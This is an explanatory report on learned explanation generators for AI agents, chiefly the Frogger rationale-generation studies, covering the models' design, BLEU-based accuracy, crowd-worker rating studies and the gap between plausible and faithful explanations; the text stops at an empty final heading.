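# Learned explanation generators for AI agents, and whether they help people predict what an agent will do

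## What is a learned explanation generator, and what is it supposed to do?

A learned explanation generator is a model that gives a reason, in everyday language, for something an AI agent has done. It learns to do this from explanations that people wrote or spoke. The agent is a separate system, which may play a game, steer a car or answer questions. The generator takes in the situation the agent faced, usually with the action the agent chose, and returns a sentence or two. The explanations are mostly meant for people who could not make sense of the agent's program, such as passengers or people working beside a robot. This work is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people.

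In the arcade game Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, hopping from log to log. A program that cannot produce language controls the frog, and with cars ahead and to the left, it moves the frog right. A second program, which had no part in that choice, then writes that there were cars to the left and in front, "so I needed to move to the right to avoid them". Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built the system that produced this sentence and tested it on the game in *Automated Rationale Generation*. The sentence reads like a player talking, but the "I" is odd because the program that wrote it did not move the frog.

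The program that moves the frog is the agent, a system that observes a situation and chooses actions. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the frog, cars and logs. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives the examples of a robot vacuum, whose policy may include reversing when it meets stairs, and a self-driving car, whose policy should include stopping for people crossing the road. The frog's agent learned its policy through reinforcement learning instead of following rules written by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

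The Frogger agent learned by a method called Q-learning, in its simplest form, where the policy rests on a table. Each row is a state and each column an action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can from then on. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule that updates an entry after every move:

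$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here r is the reward the agent received and s′ is the state it reached. The discount factor γ sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the old entry. The update moves the entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best move now available. After enough games, the agent picks the action with the highest entry in the row for its current state.

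Suppose the frog's row has these invented values: up −4.1, left −3.8, down 0.6, right 2.3. These numbers fully determine the move, but they don't show the car or whatever else made right better than up. A person who reads the row also can't tell what the agent would do if the car were one lane over, because that situation has a different row. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on Frogger, gives "the action had the highest Q value given this state" as one explanation that such an agent could offer. This explanation would be accurate but wouldn't help a layperson.

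### Learning from people's explanations

A generator of this kind learns from labelled examples. A label is the answer that a person attaches to an input. Here the input is a state together with an action, and the label is somebody's explanation of that action in that state. One example from Frogger might consist of a grid with a car on the left, a hop to the right, and the words a human player spoke on making that hop. Training adjusts the generator's internal parameters, θ, so that the human explanations become as probable as possible given the situations they belong to:

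$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(e_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

where eᵢ is the explanation a person gave for action aᵢ in state sᵢ. With enough examples the generator can produce a sentence for a state that nobody has ever commented on.

The agent's policy does not appear in that formula and affects the output only through the action it picked. Two agents that make the same move in the same state for different reasons therefore get the same explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned that explanations from a system trained on human players' explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) states that generators that learn from human explanations are really learning how people perceive an agent's behaviour.

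In Frogger, people explained their own moves, but a generator can also learn from explanations written by onlookers. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) took 6,984 dashboard-camera clips of human drivers and asked crowd workers to imagine that they were driving instructors. The workers typed what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. A label such as "because the school bus in front of it is stopping" is therefore an onlooker's guess about a human driver, and the generator has to apply what it learned from such guesses to a neural network that controls a car. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can collect the controller's own reasons.

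They partly addressed this by tying the generator to the controller's attention, a set of weights that shows which regions of the camera image can influence the driving commands. The generator then bases its sentence on roughly the same regions. They call the result an introspective explanation, and a sentence generated without that tie a rationalization. A learned generator can therefore use information from inside the agent, although its wording still comes from people watching from outside.

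The Frogger researchers deliberately made no such attempt. Their 2017 paper used the word "rationalization", which their 2019 paper changed to "rationale", partly because the older word suggests making excuses. A rationale explains an action the way a person would justify it, but the agent may not have decided that way. Ehsan and colleagues defended this approach in 2017 by arguing that people do much the same. When asked why they did something, people often don't fully know the cause and make up a plausible reason on the spot, which still gives the listener some insight into their minds. Rationales are also quick to produce, and non-experts can read them.

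*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) gives this some support. It reports that people readily explain a self-driving car's behaviour by its goals and beliefs, and that readers found explanations more satisfying when the question had invited talk of purpose than when it had discouraged it. But the comparison with human self-explanation depends on the speaker and listener having similar minds. A made-up reason from another person is informative partly because the reason that comes to mind is often close to one that would have moved either of them. The frog's table of Q-values need not resemble a human player at all.

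### Reading the explanation off the policy

Other methods start from the agent's policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that doesn't need a large collection of human explanations. The researchers first fit a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the state that ends in an action, to imitate the agent's choices. For a given state, they then list every test on the path from the tree's root to the action. A language model turns that list into a readable sentence.

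Their search-and-rescue example shows the difference. An engineer in a simulated building can clear rubble or explore rooms. From one particular position, it heads east whether its policy is to clear rubble as soon as it finds any or to explore the whole building first. The first policy's tree tests for rubble and the second's tests for unexplored rooms, so the generated explanations differ. A generator that received only the position and the step east would have to give the same reason under both policies, even though the engineer's next moves differ.

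Templates are a simpler method. Saulières describes systems that compute the probability of reaching a certain kind of state and insert it into a prewritten sentence. For the frog, the sentence might be "I moved right because this gives a 90% chance of reaching the far bank." These explanations can include only the kinds of information that the designer built into the template.

Neither route guarantees a true account. The tree is a copy of the policy, and *Decisions that Explain Themselves* objects that a copy simple enough to read usually cannot account for every decision of the original. Lipton doubts that a deep tree is any easier to understand than a compact neural network. The language model that phrases the tests may also add details that are not in them. Researchers can still check the tree by running it and the agent on the same states and counting how often they agree. *Towards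 Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses this score, known as fidelity, among the ways of testing explanations. Researchers cannot score "I moved right to avoid the car" in this way, because the sentence does not specify actions in other states until someone works out what it implies.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation's plausibility should be kept separate from its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects what determined the agent's decision. They argue that when a generator learns from human explanations, it mainly learns to be plausible, and its explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

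Suppose the frog's policy always hops right in the two leftmost columns, whatever the traffic. If the frog does this when a car happens to be near, "I moved right to avoid the car" is a plausible but false explanation. The faithful explanation is "I moved right because I was in column two," which most readers would find baffling. A reader who believed the false explanation would expect the frog to go straight up the board from the same position if the car were gone, but it would still hop right.

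The quirk is invented, but the same doubt applies to the real generator. Ehsan and colleagues trained a second version on the whole board instead of the frog's immediate surroundings. It gave a different reason for a move to the right, which was "to be more centered" and have more time to react to a car from either side. A player might well have either reason, but neither version had access to the Q-values that produced the move.

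Readers cannot tell from an explanation's wording whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings of quality measure plausibility. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful account of how the model reached it.

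Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists utility alongside plausibility and faithfulness as a quality of explanations. An explanation has utility if it helps its user achieve some goal. Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example of an explanation that is useful but not faithful. A system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect which words the model relied on.

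### What the explanation is for

Whether an explanation is useful depends on what somebody wants from it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, collected the questions that send people looking for one, among them "What did it just do?", "What will it do next?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?" Four aims matter most for agents:

- Satisfaction, which Hoffman and colleagues define as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system.
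- Trust, which is worth having only if people rely on the agent when it deserves it and hold back when it does not.
- Prediction, meaning that the reader can anticipate what the agent will do.
- Finding faults, so that a person whose robot has failed can try again, retrain it or report a bug.

The same explanation may serve some of these purposes and defeat others. "I moved right because right was the best move" has the form of an explanation but contains no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, call such explanations placebic, by analogy with a placebo. The sentence about column two would please few passengers, but an engineer looking for the quirk needs it. A generator that has learned from sensible players will tend to hide the quirk by giving a sensible reason for the move.

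Researchers disagree about how many of the aims a rationale can meet. Kim and colleagues hold that explanations not tied to a car's controller may win acceptance but are less helpful for understanding what causes the car's behaviour. Ehsan and colleagues expect natural, human-sounding rationales to make an agent's behaviour understandable to people who could not use a technical account. This is plausible, because if an agent mostly behaves as a sensible player would, a sensible player's reasons may predict its moves quite well, however the agent chose them. But the predictions fail when the agent behaves unusually, which may be when people most need them.

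Researchers evaluate explanations with two kinds of measure. A subjective measure is a person's report of how good, clear or useful an explanation seems, usually on a rating scale. On the satisfaction scale from Hoffman and colleagues, for instance, people give only opinions, such as whether an explanation has enough detail and seems complete. An objective measure scores something the person does, such as predicting the agent's next action or locating a fault. Ratings are far easier to collect, and Shymanski and colleagues criticize the field for relying on them too heavily. Only 55 of the 238 works on explaining reinforcement-learning agents that Saulières reviewed included a user study at all.

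Relying on ratings would do little harm if explanations that people rated highly also helped them predict the agent. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations give users a better mental model of the system (their working idea of how it behaves), which leads to well-placed trust and better performance. If they are wrong, developers can keep improving a generator's ratings without making the agent any easier to predict. Some recent work no longer takes this hypothesis for granted. In *Translate Policy to Language*, for example, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reward a generator according to how well its explanation lets a third party infer the agent's actual decision. For the Frogger rationales and most of what followed them, researchers still need to test whether people who say an explanation helped them understand an agent can then better predict what it will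 do.

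## How does a model learn to explain an agent from people's own explanations?

Ehsan and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built their Frogger generators in two rounds, the first in 2017 and the second in 2018 and 2019. In both, they treated explanation as a kind of translation. A translation program learns from pairs of sentences, such as an English sentence and its French version. The Frogger generators learned from pairs of game descriptions and players' explanations. No collection of such pairs existed, so the researchers made their own.

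### From 225 explanations to a grammar

For the 2017 system, 12 people on three continents recorded themselves thinking aloud while playing Frogger. They uploaded their videos to an online transcription service and matched their remarks to particular moves. This produced 225 actions, each paired with an explanation.

That is very little data for training a neural network. Marking the network's output is also hard, because a generated sentence can be a good explanation even if it shares few words with what the player said. Ehsan and colleagues dealt with both problems by writing a grammar, a set of rules that each link a kind of situation to sentences that suit it. In an invented example, if a car is directly ahead of the frog and the frog hops right, the grammar might produce "I moved right to avoid the car" or a variation. The researchers call this language semi-synthetic because a program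 assembled the sentences, which were modelled on the players' speech.

The rules work on triples (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state before the move, a is the action, and s₂ is the state after it. A state consists of the frog's coordinates and the board layout. The frog can hop in four directions or stay put. Since a rule can depend on s₂, the sentence may reflect how the move turned out, which a player choosing the move could not yet know.

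The researchers made three maps. Cars filled 25% of the road and logs filled 25% of the river on the first map, and both shares rose to 50% on the second and 75% on the third. They then used the grammar to generate a sentence for every possible triple and grouped the triples by rule. They set aside a fifth of each group for testing and copied the rest until every rule had 1,000 training examples, which kept the common rules from dominating the training data. They also blanked out a random 30% of the rows on each training board, which makes it harder for a network to memorize whole boards instead of learning which features go with which sentence.

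### Turning a board into a sentence

The network that learned from these examples is an encoder-decoder, a design researchers developed for machine translation. Its two parts train together. A program first converts the board into the network's input, a string of symbols with one symbol for a car, another for a log and so on.

The encoder reads the symbols one at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, which works as a running summary of what it has read:

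$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here xₜ is the symbol at position t, hₜ₋₁ is the summary of the symbols before it, and f is a function whose parameters change during training. A network that takes its own previous state as input is called a recurrent neural network.

The decoder is a second recurrent network, and it writes the sentence one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the words it has already written and on a summary of the board, c. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, which is the quantity that training raises:

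$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, c)$$

Suppose the decoder has written "I moved right to avoid the". If the board has a car next to the frog, a well-trained decoder gives "car" a high probability and "log" a low one.

In the simplest version, c is a single list of numbers with a fixed length, and everything the decoder can use about the board has to fit into it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. They found that translations from such a network got much worse as sentences grew longer. Their remedy, now known as attention, keeps the encoder's summary at every position and mixes these summaries afresh for each word of the output:

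$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The score eᵢⱼ measures how relevant input position j is to output word i, and the network learns to compute it. The second formula turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. To write "car", the decoder might put most of its weight on the cells around the frog. With attention, the quality of Bahdanau and colleagues' translations did not drop even for sentences of 50 words or more. This matters for Frogger because its input is much longer than an ordinary sentence. The Frogger generators use a later form of attention from *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015).

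These attention weights belong to the generator, so they show which cells affected its choice of words but not which cells affected the frog's move. Kim and colleagues tied their driving explanations to the attention of the network that controlled the car, but the Frogger generator has no such link to the agent.

The 2017 network had two layers and 300 numbers in each hidden state. It used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have learned gates that control what the network keeps and discards as it reads. It trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training examples.

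### How accurate was the 2017 generator?

To mark a generated sentence, the researchers worked out which grammar rule it most resembled. They used BLEU, a score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, devised for testing translation programs. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the wording of a candidate sentence overlaps with a reference sentence. A program counts the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It divides each count by the number of such runs in the candidate, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate that consists of "the" seven times does not get full marks. The score is then:

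$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

In this formula, c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. BP is the brevity penalty, which keeps very short candidates from scoring well.

Suppose the network writes "I moved right to avoid the truck" and the grammar contains "I moved right to avoid the car". Six of the seven words match, as do five of the six pairs of adjacent words, four of the five runs of three, and three of the four runs of four. The sentences are the same length, so there is no penalty, and the score is (6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4), or about 0.81. If the network had instead written "I moved left to avoid the car", it would still have only one wrong word, but the score would be about 0.49 because a wrong word near the middle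 of the sentence breaks more of the runs. The score doesn't measure how badly the wrong word would mislead a reader.

Papineni and colleagues warn that BLEU is meant for averages over many sentences and often disagrees with human judgment on a single one. Ehsan and colleagues did use it on single sentences, but the risk was smaller than that warning suggests because they used the score only to find which of the sentences the grammar could produce was nearest to the output. They counted the output as correct if the same rule was behind both that sentence and the test example. If several rules tied for the highest score, only one of them had to match. They discarded any output that scored below 0.7 against every sentence in the grammar.

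They compared the network with two baselines. The majority baseline always gives a sentence from the rule that applies most often on the map, and the random baseline picks at random from the sentences the grammar can produce.

| Share of cars and logs | Network | Majority baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

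So the network chose the right rule in roughly seven or eight cases out of ten, around four times as often as the majority baseline. These accuracies may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers did not report how many outputs they discarded or whether those counted as errors. If they did not count, the accuracies describe only the better-formed sentences. The test triples also came from the same maps as the training triples, so the result shows that the network could handle new positions on a familiar map, and a new map might be harder.

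The larger issue is that the network's job, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge, can be understood as learning to reproduce the grammar. A perfect score would mean that it had copied rules its makers already had. Those rules came from listening to human players, and the scoring doesn't take into account the reasons for the agent's moves. The accuracies do show that a translation network can learn which explanation suits which situation. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) fairly describes this round of work as an "existence proof".

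### Learning from players' own words

Writing the grammar took a lot of work, and a different game would have needed a different grammar. In 2018, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the grammar with a way of collecting explanations that could be used directly for training (*Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*).

Players took a tutorial and then played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on their microphone. During the pause, which they could shorten or extend, they explained the move they had just made. Speech-recognition software transcribed their words, and they could correct the text. In a trial with 14 players, people often repeated a move for the same reason, so Ehsan and colleagues added a button that reused the previous explanation. After the game, players stepped through a replay of all their moves,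 with the explanations alongside, and made any final changes.

The pause ties each remark to one move, as training requires. But it also means that players explained each move after making it. They might describe a lucky hop as a careful one, and the generator would learn to explain such hops as careful.

Sixty people recruited online each spent about 36 minutes on the task, and together they supplied more than 2,000 explanations. The researchers did no cleaning of their own, and some speech recognition errors seem to have remained. One generated explanation for a hop to the left includes a plan to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen", where the players had presumably said "log".

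The new network was again an encoder-decoder with attention, but it used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTM units, because there was so little training data. Its input was a fixed-length sequence of 261 symbols covering the objects on the board, the frog's position, the most recent action and the number of lives left. The decoder had a vocabulary of 1,104 words.

| | 2017 system | 2018–2019 system |
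|---|---|---|
| Players | 12 | 60 |
| Explanations collected | 225 | More than 2,000 |
| Sentences used in training | Written by a grammar modelled on the players | The players' own |
| Input | Board before the move, action, board after it | Board, frog's position, last action, lives left |
| Recurrent units | LSTM, hidden size 300 | GRU, hidden size 256 |
| Training | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Automatic accuracy | 0.687 to 0.80 | None |

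The last row shows that when the researchers gave up the grammar for freely spoken explanations, they no longer had a rule to check an output against. Ehsan and Riedl describe the evaluation in this round as entirely human-based. From then on, the evidence that the generator worked came from people's ratings of its sentences.

### A narrow view and a wide view

Ehsan and colleagues trained the two versions of the new network that gave different reasons for a hop to the right. The focused-view generator gets a window of 7 by 7 cells around the frog, a size the researchers chose because a Q-learning agent can play Frogger well with it. The complete-view generator gets the whole board. During training, each cell in its input had a 20% chance of being replaced with a dummy value, so that the network would draw on every part of the board and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

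The researchers expected short, local explanations from the focused view and more detailed ones, with signs of planning, from the complete view, and their sample outputs fit this. When the frog hops backwards, the focused-view explanation is "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." For the same hop, the complete-view explanation says that "the middle log was not going to come in time" and then mentions lining up the next jumps. The generator was only producing the kind of thing that players had said on similar boards, even though this explanation sounds as if something had worked out when the log would arrive.

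Only the complete-view generator had dummy values in its training boards, so the comparison can't establish how much of the difference in style comes from the wider view and how much from the masking.

Ehsan and Riedl say that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", whereas the complete view can include information that the agent's algorithm does not use. If the agent's Q-table covers only the 7 by 7 window, a truck outside the window cannot have affected the move, and a complete-view explanation that mentions it must be wrong about the cause. A focused-view explanation can't make this mistake, but it can still give a false reason from inside the window, as in the invented case of the frog that always hops right in column two.

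In the user studies, however, most participants preferred the complete-view explanations, even though these could mention things the agent could not have taken into account.

### What the generator never receives

The 2019 paper describes its method as translating an agent's "internal state and action data representations" into language. The internal state here is only the agent's encoding of the board. The generator does not receive the Q-values, the rewards that shaped them, or any sign of how close the agent came to choosing another move. Its explanation would therefore sound equally confident whether the frog only slightly preferred right to up or moving up would have killed it.

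Ehsan and colleagues present this as a strength. The method works with any agent, however it was trained, provided that its states and actions can be written as symbols. It doesn't even need an artificial agent. For the videos in their 2019 user studies, the researchers fed moves made by human players to the generator. It explained these moves the same way it would have explained a Q-learning agent's, because its input doesn't show who or what chose the move.

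Mark Riedl, who led the project, told Quartz that the system predicts how humans would describe its situation and does not directly report what it is doing. One early output was "Looking forward to a hopping spot to jump to catch my breath". The article explains that the program was in a situation like one in which a human player had used similar words, and was not looking forward to anything. The headline, *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand*, is misleading because it suggests that the system had a monologue to translate.

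The researchers' 2018 paper acknowledges that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process of an agent", which the 2019 paper softens to "do not necessarily reveal". *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same distinction for large language models. It argues that a model deserves credit for generating rationales if it produces plausible reasons, but that explaining a decision requires evidence about where the decision came from.

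The change of name from "rationalization" to "rationale" partly reflects this. Ehsan and colleagues wanted to avoid the suggestion of excuses, and also to signal that "the agency lies with the receiver", meaning the person who interprets the explanation. On this view, a rationale succeeds if it helps its reader make sense of the agent, whether or not it matches the agent's own computation. This fits the aims of the project, which Upol Ehsan described in a 2019 Georgia Tech news release as more about understanding how people perceive AI systems than about building new technology.

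The researchers also defend rationale generation because it is fast. It gives up an accurate view of how the agent makes decisions to provide an immediate answer, which suits people who work alongside an agent in real time. They suggest adding other kinds of explanation for anyone who needs a deeper account. The argument from speed is stronger for agents that might take a long time to explain accurately, such as one that searches through thousands of possible futures. In Frogger, a rationale saves little time because a program can look up the four or five relevant Q-values at once.

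### The limits of the method, and what came later

Frogger is an easy case because the frog moves in separate hops, which provide natural places to stop and ask for an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues also chose it because the reasons for each action are easy to separate. A driver in traffic cannot stop for ten seconds to explain each turn of the wheel, and they say that collecting explanations in such settings without disturbing people is an unsolved part of their method. They also did not know how much more data a larger world would need. All the results come from one game, and Riedl told Quartz that the system would need new training for any other task. Users also cannot question a rationale or ask for a different one.

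Later projects have made progress on collecting the data, mostly for other purposes. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used language-processing tools to transcribe and annotate the speech of 640 people playing a number game. Psychologists had largely given up studies of this size because of the labour involved. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a way to avoid pauses. Annotators speak while they play, commenting on at least three key moments per minute, and software uses timestamps to match their words to their key presses. A language model tidies the transcripts. The developers used the data to train a model to play games.

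*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded 64 people as they worked out the rules of 25 unfamiliar puzzle games, and aligned their speech with 136,876 actions. The players did not voice every change in their thinking, even with an on-screen reminder to keep talking. Sometimes they expressed a new insight only as an exclamation, and the researchers had to infer from the next few moves what the player had understood. Recording continuous speech therefore avoids interrupting players but leaves many moves unexplained. The Frogger study avoided these gaps by pausing the game to ask for an explanation of every move.

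*Apprentice* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model instead of people to write explanations for 598,700 steps of play across nine browser games. For each step, the model receives the preceding steps, the move, and the screens before and after it, which is close to the triple that the Frogger researchers used in 2017. The model is told that it was the player and asked to write down "what was in your mind". It is also forbidden to mention anything that only the later screen reveals, a precaution that the Frogger grammar lacked.

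Zhou and colleagues use these rationales to train another game-playing agent and do not present them to people as explanations. The moves come from programs that the researchers wrote by hand, one for each game, with explicit rules for choosing every action. The code therefore contains the true reason for each move, but the language model writes its rationale without seeing that reason.

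## What did crowd workers' ratings of these explanations show?

Ehsan and colleagues tested the Frogger explanations on crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. In one study of the 2017 generator and two of its successor, the workers watched videos of moves, read explanations of them and gave their opinions. They liked the generated explanations better than most of the alternatives. It is much less clear whether the workers learned anything about the agent from the explanations.

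### Three robots that moved identically

In the 2017 study, 53 workers imagined being confined to a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch the food they needed to survive. The robots' trips were games of Frogger with new graphics. All three robots made the same moves and differed only in the information they gave about them. Robot A gave explanations from the neural network. Robot B announced each move without a reason, as in "I will move right". Robot C displayed only the numerical utility values behind its choices.

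Each worker watched three videos of robots succeeding and three of robots failing, and then ranked the robots by how satisfying their expressions were. Robot A received the most first places, Robot B the most second places and Robot C the most third places. To check that this was more than chance, the researchers used the Friedman test, which applies when the same people rank several things:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - 3n(k+1)$$

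Here n is the number of people (53), k is the number of robots (3), and Rⱼ is the sum of the ranks that robot j received. If nobody had a preference, the three sums would be similar and the result would rarely exceed 6. The result was 45.481. It would have been 106 if all 53 people had given the same order, so the workers tended strongly toward the same order but were far from unanimous. Robot A's lead over Robot B was statistically significant (p = 0.0059), as were both robots' leads over Robot C (p < 0.001). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real preference.

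Since the robots moved identically, the ranking must reflect what they expressed. Robot A added reasons to the kind of announcements Robot B made, but it also used more words and seemed to have a personality, and the workers' comments show that this mattered. One wrote that Robot A "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another couldn't wait to see what it would say next. A worker who preferred Robot B complained that Robot A "talks too much". Still, the most common reason workers gave for putting Robot A first was that it explained its actions.

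The crowd workers might have valued a bad reason too. The study had no robot that was just as chatty and friendly but gave irrelevant reasons, so it can't show how much Robot A's success depended on its explanations fitting the situation. Ehsan and colleagues recognized this gap and proposed adding more and more error to the explanations to find out when people would lose confidence.

People can form a good impression of an agent because they don't understand it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a later study with the same three kinds of explanation, in which people with no background in AI couldn't understand the numbers and so assumed that the robot must be intelligent. This complicates the idea that Robot C came last simply because people dislike what they can't understand.

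### Ratings for five moves

The first of the 2019 studies included a simple check on whether a rationale had to fit the move to be rated well. Ehsan and colleagues showed 128 workers five videos, each of a single hop by the frog (two up, and one each down, left and right). Each video came with three unlabelled rationales: one from the generator, one picked at random from the explanations that players had recorded, and one that three researchers had unanimously chosen as the best human explanation of that move. For half of the workers, the generated rationales came from the focused-view generator, which receives only the cells around the frog. For the other half, they came from the complete-view generator, which receives the whole board.

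The workers scored every rationale from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed with four statements:

- Confidence: the rationale makes me confident that the character can do its task.
- Human-likeness: it looks as if a human made it.
- Adequate justification: it adequately justifies the action.
- Understandability: it helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both generators' explanations scored significantly higher than the random explanations on all four statements, and the best human explanations scored significantly higher than those from both generators. A Georgia Tech news release called the generated rationales "a close second".

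The random explanations were easy to beat because one might mention a log while the frog was in traffic, and anyone watching the video would notice. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that this baseline was low and said that beating it showed only that the generated rationales were not nonsensical. A harder test would have used an explanation that a player gave for the same kind of move in the same part of the board, or a stock sentence such as "I moved right to avoid the car". Higher ratings than those would have shown that the generator responded to details of the situation.

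Another weakness is that workers rated explanations for only five moves. The researchers stopped at five because workers in a trial run became tired beyond that point. Each person gave 60 scores, for a total of 7,680, but these cover only five sentences from each generator. More workers would have made the average scores for those ten sentences more precise, but would not have shown whether the generators' other sentences were as good.

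The scores also depended on which other explanations workers saw. The best human explanations scored lower with workers who saw them beside complete-view rationales than with workers who saw them beside focused-view ones. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that people were probably rating the three rationales against each other. The overall averages fit this conclusion. Complete-view rationales scored higher than focused-view ones, but the two groups' averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.79), apparently because the human explanations lost roughly what the generated ones gained.

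This is a problem especially for the understandability scores. If a score of 4 meant that a sentence gave the reader a certain amount of insight into the agent, the score should not fall much when a better-written sentence appears beside it. The layout also made it impossible to test that insight, because everyone read all three rationales for a move. Even if they had then predicted the frog's next move, nobody could have told which rationale had helped.

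### Choosing between the two styles

The two halves of that study had different participants, and Ehsan and colleagues cautioned in their first report, in 2018, that it could only suggest which style was better. They therefore recruited another 65 workers to compare the two styles directly, using the same rationales. They asked the workers which style gave them more confidence in the agent, and which they would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake or from one that had done something unexpected but not wrong.

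| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 15 | 48 |
| Failure | 17 | 46 |
| Unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 |

Each row adds up to 63, two fewer than the number of participants. Participants chose the complete view 2.5 to 3.2 times as often as the alternative, and all three results were significant (p < 0.001).

In comments explaining their ratings, the workers described the focused-view rationales as clear but short-sighted, and the complete-view ones as evidence of an agent that thinks ahead. Several expected practical benefits from the complete-view rationales. One thought that knowing the agent's plans would let people catch mistakes before they happened, and another expected to find the faulty step in the agent's reasoning and fix it. Most accepted clumsy grammar in return for detail, although some thought a mistake would be easier to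 find if the robot explained one step at a time.

These comments imply that detailed rationales help people foresee and correct what an agent does, but the study didn't test this. The questions about failure and unexpected behaviour were about an imaginary robot, so the answers show what people think they would want if something went wrong. There is also reason to doubt that detailed rationales would help, because the generator had no access to any plan the agent had. Someone who relied on a complete-view rationale to catch a mistake early would be watching for steps the agent might never have considered.

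### What the raters were judging

Ehsan and colleagues grouped the workers' written comments from the 128-person study under five qualities to find the reasons for the scores. The workers wanted a rationale to describe the situation accurately, read well, show awareness of the game's rules and dangers, show planning, and be relatable, giving reasons in a way they recognized.

The ratings contain some information about whether the rationales correctly described what happened on the board, because workers could compare each sentence with the video. One worker reported very low confidence in rationales that referred to an object that wasn't there or got the order of events wrong. But workers couldn't see what had produced the agent's move, so they couldn't check whether a rationale gave the real reason for it.

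Crowd workers judged the rationales by comparing them with their own thinking. One worker decided whether a rationale aided understanding by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Others gave high human-likeness ratings to rationales that mirrored their own thoughts. Ehsan and colleagues found that the more relatable a rationale was, the higher it scored for understandability. A generator trained on players' explanations should do well by this standard.

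But a reader who already had the same reason in mind learns little from the explanation. It will confirm the reader's guess about the agent even if that guess is wrong. Only an unfamiliar reason would change the reader's expectations, and explanations that give one score lower when judged this way. If the frog really did hop right because it was in column two, a rationale giving that reason would score badly on relatability and probably on understandability.

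The workers' standard suited the moves they saw because human players made those moves, although the Georgia Tech release describes spectators watching an AI agent play. This was a favourable case for the generator, since reasons learned from people are more likely to fit a person's move than the move of a trained agent that plays differently from people. The confidence scores therefore reflect how people felt about a human's play with a program's commentary. The study provides no ratings of rationales for an agent that plays oddly.

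The statement closest to this report's question is "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." People who rate it are assessing their own understanding. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on how people use AI advice, notes that people sometimes believe they understand a model better than they do, so self-rated understanding can differ from tested understanding. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found such a gap for game-playing agents. None of the three Frogger studies could have detected one, because no participant had to predict a move.

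### The case for measuring perception

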